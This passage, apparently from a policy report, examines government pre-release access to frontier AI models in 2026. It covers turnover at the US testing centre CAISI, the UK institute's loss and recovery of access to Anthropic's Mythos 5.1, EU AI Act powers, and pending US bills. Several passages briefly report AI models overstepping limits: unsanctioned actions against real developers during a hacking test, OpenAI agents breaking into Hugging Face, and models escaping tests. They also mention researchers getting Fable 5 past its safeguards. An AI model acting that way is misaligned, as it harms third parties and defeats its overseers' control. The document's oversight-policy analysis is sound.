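Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, was certain of the motive for Burns's removal. He pointed out on social media that Burns had relocated and given up valuable Anthropic shares to take the job, only to receive "a punch in the face" from his country. He called the removal "a dumb but predictable own goal". Ball's certainty adds little to the evidence about the motive, because he did not claim in the quoted posts to have witnessed the decision. His point about what Burns lost is better supported. A laboratory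 researcher considering a similar move now has reason to fear losing both the shares and the job, and the centre may find such people harder to recruit.

Burns had worked at Anthropic for about 16 months, so some of the people who decide on access there probably knew him. To officials in a dispute with the company, the same job could make him seem loyal to it. Giving up his stock dealt with the financial conflict but could not remove that suspicion. Yet Mitchell noted an Axios report that the National Security Agency was already using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only about 40 organisations had received. The administration could evidently get an Anthropic model without having a former Anthropic employee run its testing centre.

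His ties might also have been less useful in the job than they appear. Federal impartiality rules would probably have required him to get the department's permission to handle Anthropic's tests in his first year. He would also have overseen tests of unreleased models from Anthropic's competitors, who might have been wary of showing them to him, though no company is known to have objected.

### Three agreements and a deleted announcement

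On 5 May 2026, twelve days after Burns's removal, CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) carried a statement by Fall, who had been director for less than two weeks, that independent and rigorous measurement was essential to understanding frontier AI. Unless the companies settled their terms very quickly, other officials had done much of the negotiating before he arrived, and probably before Burns arrived. The agreements are therefore good evidence that companies would sign during a change of director, but we can't tell from them whether Burns would have obtained deeper access or faster delivery of models.

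Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website within a week and that the link later led to CAISI's general website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. In June, people familiar with the matter told the Journal that the White House had ordered the removal while it completed an executive order on testing.

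Neither article reported that any of the companies had withdrawn. In July, Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* still named all three, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, as companies whose unreleased models CAISI's scientists examined. The article described the centre's work in general terms and did not identify a recent test.

A more lasting restriction came after the executive order of 2 June, when administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect. The centre continued to evaluate models internally. According to the Journal's sources, the order was a victory for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who wanted to give security more weight. Other officials were annoyed because they thought it gave a new group the work that CAISI already did. Publication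 stopped because of a dispute within the government, while Fall was still in charge and companies were still cooperating.

OpenAI sided with CAISI and spoke to administration officials about preserving the centre's power. Fall had no known connection with OpenAI, so the company was more likely defending its working relationship with the centre than a personal tie to its head. It may also have feared review by national-security officials instead. AI analysts told the Journal that companies might have to change their release plans if they expected such officials to find a model risky and slow its launch.

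### Fall's resignation and an acting director

The Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July 2026 that Fall was resigning, three months after his appointment, but gave no reason. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a department official said that the appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. The department's April statement to the Daily Signal had called Fall "the next Director" and had not mentioned a time limit. The official's explanation could still be true, but it is also convenient for a department losing its second director in three months.

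Fall's career had been in government science. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does technology research. According to Hansen, he had also held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and in the White House science office. This background could make him acceptable to the administration, but it gave laboratories no obvious personal reason to trust him.

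Raman, who came from Purdue University (NIST, 2026), had been sworn in as director of NIST only on 30 June. He became acting head of CAISI three weeks later while still running NIST. Commerce told Axios that it expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks". It had apparently not done so by 8 November, when the Associated Press reported that the head of NIST was still acting director. The centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, named no director later that month. Raman was therefore apparently still in charge at the start of December 2026.

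The centre kept working under him, but little of what it published concerns access. Its page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June with downloadable weights. NIST has also announced guidance, issued under the centre's new name, on preparing for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI. The Associated Press's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. But neither publication covers an unreleased American model, which would have helped show that companies were still sharing such models. Congress had begun asking about the missing reports in August. Outsiders' evidence of access after Fall's departure comes mostly from what the companies choose to disclose.

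### Did Jay Clayton take over the tests?

On 4 October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). Clayton leads it with three other officials, including the Pentagon's chief technology officer. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, it will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. The quoted parts of the announcement do not mention testing.

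Clayton could well influence which tests matter to the government, but there is no public evidence that he arranges them. According to its page in late November, the centre was still responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers and leading "unclassified evaluations" of risks to national security. That description does not specify who leads classified evaluations.

Two White House officials, Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, have a better documented role. CNA relayed a report by The Information on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. Lutnick had invited both to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination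 with the Commerce Department.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. A company might therefore still be speaking to the same specialists while different people decide what happens to their findings.

The rules for the wider testing framework are not public either. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for key documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that Cairncross's office had declined to produce them. Without the documents, it is hard to tell who approaches a company, who approves a test and whether Clayton is involved in either.

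### Skill, speed and candour

The number of companies with known agreements rose from two to five during the turnover, but an agreement helps little if the people who could use it have left. In 2025, CAISI needed specialists in both computer security and the hijacking of AI agents to find two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The Associated Press reported that the centre "has experienced departures", but gave no names or numbers, and there is no public comparison of its technical staff before and after the turnover. A centre with such a small budget could lose a great deal of expertise if a few people resigned. The planned transfer of three senior officials might have a similar effect, unless they continued to supervise the testing.

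Delays to testing would be just as hard to see. An acting director who also runs NIST has less time to settle a dispute with a laboratory, and a request that needs approval from several offices may reach the company late. The changes of leadership are not known to have delayed or cancelled any test. The documented delays are in appointing a permanent director and publishing results.

The testers and the companies may have become more or less candid with each other. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic. An Anthropic engineer might now hesitate to show a weakness to testers from the same department. But a company may also speak more freely if it knows its embarrassing results will stay secret.

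The centre has clearly been less open with the public since the order to stop publishing assessments. Some critics told the Associated Press that the administration might also alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, but the AP's report gives no example of a changed finding.

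## Britain's loss and recovery of access in 2026

In the spring of 2026, while the American centre was changing directors, the British institute had better access to Anthropic's most capable models than any other government body outside the United States. In September Anthropic released a new model without first giving it to the British testers, and three weeks later Politico reported that the White House had asked for such delays. Britain regained at least some access in October, after talks between the two governments.

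### From Mythos Preview to the June restrictions

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and kept it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The UK AISI was the only non-American government organisation to receive it for safety testing and published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In an open letter to business leaders, the UK government called the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed".

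This access had diplomatic value. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The companies also benefited. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July that the safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

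Anthropic's next models of this class were Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, which lacked Fable's safety filters and was available only to invited organisations. According to the transcript on Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had been among a handful of organisations with "both Mythos and Fable" before release.

By the time of that debate, Anthropic had switched both models off. On 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts. The order, issued under export controls (rules on which goods and technologies may go to foreigners), covered Anthropic's own foreign employees too. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent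 it sets*. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

Officials acted after Amazon researchers reportedly got Fable 5 to perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic replied that other models already in use could perform the same tasks. The dispute did not concern Britain, but the order made no known exception for allied governments. Judging by the order's wording, the institute probably lost access to both models for a time.

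Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June he let listed trusted partners, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 without an export licence, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick wrote that, in return, the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, and that Mythos 5 would stay with approved US organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so outsiders cannot tell how much influence the commitment to coordinate gave the government over the next release.

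Britain's Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government departments, ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models. The Financial Times reported this in August, according to a Russian-language summary in Minval Politika, *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

### A release without British testers

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Its announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The company said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to reach more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible.

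About a week later the Financial Times reported that the British institute had not received Mythos 5.1, although comparable American organisations had. A British government source told the paper that national-security officials feared this was the start of a trend. The institute could still examine the model later, but, as eWeek pointed out, it had missed the period when Anthropic could change the safeguards before launch.

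OpenAI, by contrast, let the institute test GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model, before releasing it to the public that same week. In IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson cited this test as a sign that Britain was still working closely with the industry.

The same article called this the first time that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The Financial Times went further and reported that no company had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Both claims conflict with Politico's 2024 report that Anthropic had released Claude 3 without a British test. Unnamed insiders disputed that report, but the press should at least have qualified the word "first". A safer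 claim is that Mythos 5.1 is the first model Anthropic is publicly known to have withheld since it began sharing models with the institute in June 2024. Even this could be wrong, because the government does not disclose which models the institute receives.

The reason for the exclusion seems to have been new. In 2024 the companies and the institute were arguing about how testing should work. By September 2026 the institute had tested earlier Mythos models, but Anthropic excluded it along with every other organisation outside the United States.

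### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to CNA, Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article appeared in Business Standard. There is therefore good evidence that the White House made a request, but nobody has published its text or date.

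The senior official said that the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them. This order makes some sense, because a model that can find unknown security flaws is more dangerous to systems that nobody has repaired. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If that was accurate, American reviewers must have finished with GPT-6 Astra before the British testers received it. Otherwise the policy had exceptions or was newer than the official implied.

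The request was formally only for the Americans to get access first. But the British institute's most thorough tests take several weeks, so if an American review ended shortly before a launch, the institute would have time for little more than automated checks.

Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, which wrote that the company appeared to have complied so far. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and its answer to the White House is not public. According to *ΗΠΑ*, enikos.gr's fuller Greek account of Politico's story, the companies had to choose between withholding models from one of the world's best-resourced government testers and displeasing the White House.

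Some coverage went beyond the evidence. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Its subheading described a second refusal by Anthropic within a month. But the three models were already out when Politico published its story, and neither company had answered the reporter's questions. It is unknown whether the British institute tested any of the models before launch.

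### What Britain regained after 17 days

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Butcher wrote that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, and that this had prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Politico had described a request rather than an order, and had not established that the request came before the model's release.

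*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the interval between the Politico and Telegraph reports. But the White House must have made its request before 24 September, and by 11 October the institute had been without Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days.

Narayan confirmed part of the Telegraph's account the next day. He said the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Argon is Google's model, and the reported White House request had concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic, so his one named example is weak evidence that those two had resumed sharing. He used the future tense about access more generally, saying he was "very confident" that Britain "will be able to test the latest generation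 of models". Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, so they could more easily avoid describing what had returned.

Neither government has published any conditions for the restored access. The institute may still have to wait for an American review, and the White House may be able to exclude particular models. The administration's testing framework, which might settle these questions, was also unpublished. Conner (2026) wrote on 13 October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, that it was unclear whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

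The clearest evidence of renewed cooperation came in December, when the institute published results for two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Each had to take control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended.

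The testers used versions with the safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers cannot normally get these, so OpenAI almost certainly supplied them for testing. But the published account does not establish whether the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

The table lists what is known about British access to the main models of 2026.

| Model | Developer | British access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Tested in April, when the public could not use it |
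| Fable 5 | Anthropic | Before release, according to a minister |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Tested, with findings published in August |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Tested before release |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | None before release, later access unconfirmed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Under test on 12 October, timing relative to release unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Results published in December, timing relative to release unclear |

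### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1

Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision. The best-supported reason is a request from the American government. The White House made such a request at some point, the senior official called it standing policy, and Anthropic tied wider access to coordination with the government in its launch announcement. Some Whitehall officials already suspected this in early September but had no confirmation. There is no document or named witness to show that the White House made the request for Mythos 5.1 in particular before 1 September.

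Export rules may have played a part, but nobody has published an export order covering Mythos 5.1. The June order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's promise to coordinate on future models could have covered Mythos 5.1 without a new order, but a company can legally refuse a request, whereas it cannot legally breach an export control. Reddie noted that it is unsettled how these controls apply when foreigners use a model over the internet while it stays on American computers.

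Europe's experience suggests that the obstacle was specific to the newest model. In September, after months of talks, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5, but it did not get Mythos 5.1 either. By then there was evidently no general ban on sharing restricted Anthropic models with foreigners, since a foreign public body had received one.

Anthropic may also have acted out of caution. Fear of a penalty from Washington is a more plausible motive than worry about a leak, which would have to be specific to the new version because the British institute had already handled Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. The company had lost its best products for nearly three weeks in June and, according to Minval Politika, was preparing to sell shares to the public within weeks. Under the sharing calculation set out earlier, a penalty at home can outweigh any amount of trust in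 a foreign tester. This is a reasonable reading of Anthropic's incentives, but nobody at the company has given this explanation on the record.

The idea that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute in retaliation is conjecture, supported only by the timing. In August the institute had reported that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions targeting real software developers during a hacking test, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The institute cautioned that the test conditions did not reflect the model's commercial use. Anthropic was about to sell shares and might well have resented the publicity. However, the institute had also caught OpenAI's agents taking unauthorised actions, and OpenAI still let it test GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own in July, and it withheld Mythos 5.1 from everyone outside the United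 States, including organisations that had never criticised it.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thought the decision was "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. If he is right, the influence that the institute's April test earned Britain among other countries may have made some American officials less willing to share models, though no official has given this as a reason.

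### What "trusted relationships" could secure

Henry de Zoete had been the institute's director for about a month when he had to explain to Parliament why it did not have the model. The Business and Trade Committee was already annoyed with him. In a letter of 7 September, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained that the institute had taken until that week to confirm a meeting requested in July, but he did not mention Mythos (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

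In a letter to Byrne that month, de Zoete acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Mythos 5.1. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it. He said the institute still had strong relationships with all the leading developers and pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra. He attributed this access to the institute's "trusted relationships", which let it "test a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

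This is one of the few official statements that relationships produce access. However, De Zoete was writing about the institute's relationships, and in the published extracts he doesn't name any tester or laboratory employee, or mention a shared past. A company could trust the institute just as easily because it produces useful findings and keeps secrets as because of old friendships. De Zoete also had an obvious reason to reassure a committee that was losing patience.

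His wording allows exceptions. "A range of models" does not mean all models, and a company could argue that a version ending in ".1" is not an industry-wide jump. That argument would be weak for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic promoted as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity.

Before September, the relationships had been valuable. Anthropic chose the British institute over every other foreign government body in April, and OpenAI shared GPT-6 Astra when it could have followed Anthropic's example. But the relationships were not enough to secure Mythos 5.1 once the American government had a say in who received it. If Anthropic withheld the model to comply with Washington, its engineers may have trusted the British testers as much as before.

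Former employment does not explain the difference between the two companies well, because Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview in April even though none of the institute's leaders was known to have worked there.

Anthropic also had prominent British connections. Rishi Sunak had been advising the company since 2025, and Matt Clifford was joining it. Clifford may have arrived too late to affect the release of Mythos 5.1, and there is no evidence that either man took part in the decision. Their presence at least shows that the institute was not guaranteed access to a company's model just because its supporters worked there.

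The relationship between the British and US governments was apparently the one that mattered in October. The Telegraph credited Narayan's behind-the-scenes lobbying. He attributed his confidence to "the conversations we've had" and described a long-standing, trusting relationship with the United States. Nobody has reported that a tester persuaded a former colleague to reopen access. Narayan also warned that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

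Byrne's committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, took a similar view. Its *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, called the institute's work "invaluable" but concluded that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release".

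## Laws that give governments access to models

A legal right of access would let a public body make an unwilling company hand over a model. In December 2026 the European Union had such a right in force, although it probably did not cover models still in testing. American state laws mainly produced documents rather than access to models, and several bills were pending in Congress. British ministers had not kept Labour's 2024 promise to legislate.

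### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task. It puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can start by requesting the documentation that the Act requires of a model's provider, and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The provider must answer by a deadline the Commission sets.

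*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. The office may do this to check compliance if the documents it received were insufficient. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists, and in that case it does not have to ask for documents first.

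Article 92 mentions access through an API or other technical means, "including source code". In July 2026, the European Commission specified what this could involve in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). A request may cover the model's weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. It may extend to every level of access the company gives its own employees.

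The British institute had to bargain with the companies over weights and logging in 2023. The Commission may order a company to switch off logging as far as needed to keep the evaluation secret.

Each request has its own deadline; neither the Act nor the regulation sets a standard one. The Commission may extend the deadline if the company gives good reasons. The request may also set a minimum connection speed, so that a company cannot comply by providing a connection too slow to use.

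A company that intentionally or negligently refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. But the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply, so the company could launch a model well before paying a fine.

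The Commission may appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. Under the July regulation, it must first consider any personnel, management, ownership or resources an expert shares with companies, as well as the expert's contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, and a company may object in writing to the expert chosen for its model.

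The Commission weighs these factors, and none automatically disqualifies an expert. A researcher who left OpenAI six months ago would probably have to explain that job, but one who left three years ago might not, even with close friends still at the company. Even so, these rules for outside experts are more specific than anything the British government has published about its own testers' former employers.

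### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His date may be more reliable because his firm represents model providers in the EU.

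One set of requests covered security, independent outside evaluation and post-release monitoring. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

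Some coverage in October had already called this an investigation, but Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first step, which an investigation could follow. The Commission has not announced using Article 92, so nobody yet knows how a frontier laboratory would respond to a European demand for its weights.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to use the access it receives. It has about 125 staff, and Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said this was nowhere near enough, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

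### Models that have not reached the European market

The text of the Act suggests that it gives no right to see a model that exists only inside a laboratory. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping at that stage.

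A company puts a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model there, whether free or paid. Supplying a handful of European customers could be enough, but supplying only American organisations probably would not. On this reading, the Commission could not have used Article 92 to demand access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, when Anthropic offered it only in the United States.

It is less clear whether the EU AI Act covers models used only inside the company. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company also puts a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and makes that system available or puts it into service. Models used for purely internal processes are exempt, unless they are models with systemic risk. If a laboratory's staff in an EU country relied on an unreleased frontier model for their daily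 work, the Commission could argue that the Act already applied, though it is not known to have done so.

A Commission official has said that the EU would not apply the Act during testing, but that the Act would become applicable if a model got out and affected the European market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents running on OpenAI models broke into it in July 2026 during an internal OpenAI test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which quotes the official, says that such a broad interpretation could lead to the first legal clashes with the companies.

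Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, have taken the narrower view that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The Commission rejects this, but even if it is right, it would get access only after a model had escaped, which is too late for a test meant to prevent escapes.

The Commission has one power that could matter close to a launch. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the Commission finds an apparent breach of the Act, it may order a company not to make a model available on the market. A company that expected such an order might prefer to show the model to the AI Office early. This power can put pressure on particular companies, but it does not require companies to submit every new model.

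### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and carry out adversarial testing, but it does not specify that outsiders must do the work. Virkkunen nevertheless told reporters in November that the Act obliges companies to have outside experts test very capable models.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, completed in July 2025, contains a more specific commitment. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators examine models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. They are exempt if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for qualified evaluators and cannot find any.

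Under the Code, evaluators should also get adequate time and access. But the company chooses them and could use a private group without involving any government. The AI Office receives the company's report on the model but would still have to use Article 92 to get access to the model itself.

### State laws in America

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI that mainly require companies to disclose how they manage risks, report incidents or undergo audits. None is known to let a government tester demand access to a model.

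California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model they release. The report must describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

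New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Audits bring an outsider into the company but do not necessarily involve testing a model. An auditor might read records and interview staff to check whether the company followed its own safety plan. That could show that the company had not followed the plan, but it would not reveal a dangerous ability that the company's own tests had missed.

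### Bills in Congress

Two federal bills would let a government agency obtain the model itself. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers would have to supply a model's code, weights and training data on request, and could not deploy an advanced system without taking part, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The second bill, introduced on 10 November 2026, would let the National Security Agency demand models before release.

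The FRONTIER Act relies on reports and auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a version that would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override only weaker state laws.

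*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan's version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Neither article mentions a right for CAISI to receive a model.

Anthropic's draft bill would also give the main testing role to private evaluators. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models. They would have 72 hours to report certain imminent risks to the department. Under the framework behind the bill, the rules would apply only to developers that build very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research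 budget above $1 billion.

Under the draft, the Commerce Department could stop a release only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable risk of disaster in the near term, meaning more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The department's June order against Anthropic did not require a judge's approval, which may explain why the company wanted a judge involved.

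A bill to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close the centre. The House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's version on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But a permanent office can still depend on companies' consent, and there is no sign in the coverage that this bill would change that.

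The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test with an unreleased model. The bill is not known to give the government a right to examine a model beforehand.

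| Law or proposal | Who could examine the model | Before release? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission or experts it appoints | Probably not while in testing | In force |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Yes | Not passed |
| Bill of 10 November 2026 | National Security Agency | Yes | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors, to an unclear extent | Unclear | Under revision |
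| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators | Unclear | Private draft |
| CAISI bill | CAISI, if the company agrees | If the company agrees | Passed a House committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody | No | In a House committee |

Pressure for compulsory evaluation grew during the autumn. On 16 September, a coalition including Consumer Reports and FAR.AI wrote to Senate leaders that auditing must be "both mandatory and conducted independently", in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). In November, Dario Amodei published principles for legislation that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

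The November elections made such a law more likely but did not settle what it would contain. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Ted Lieu, the kill-switch bill's main sponsor, wants Congress to pass it before then. He will join the House Democratic leadership in January.

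President Trump could still veto a bill. Even if every Democrat voted to override him, the override would need at least 11 Republican votes in the Senate and, based on the seats counted so far, 31 in the House. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But his administration has pressed companies to submit models for testing, so he might accept a narrower bill about national security.

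### Britain's promised law

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie quotes the pledge in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* and argues that the government should now keep it.

The commitment weakened soon after the election. In its legislative plans, set out in the King's Speech of July 2024, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers.

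Parliament could establish the institute as a separate legal body, which would make it harder for a minister to abolish, without giving it any power over companies. Parliament could also give the technology secretary the power to demand models while leaving the institute inside the department.

Neither had happened when Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. In October the institute was still receiving models "under voluntary agreements", as The Indian Express put it.

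On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He announced a cabinet committee on AI and said he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027. One aim would be to let independent experts check how developers manage risks.

Compliance with his requests to companies was still voluntary. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he asked them to be transparent and was "offering" the institute's expertise for independent evaluation. The only bill named in the announcement is on cybersecurity and covers essential services, data centres and IT providers. The Budget included another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the statement does not give the testers' share.

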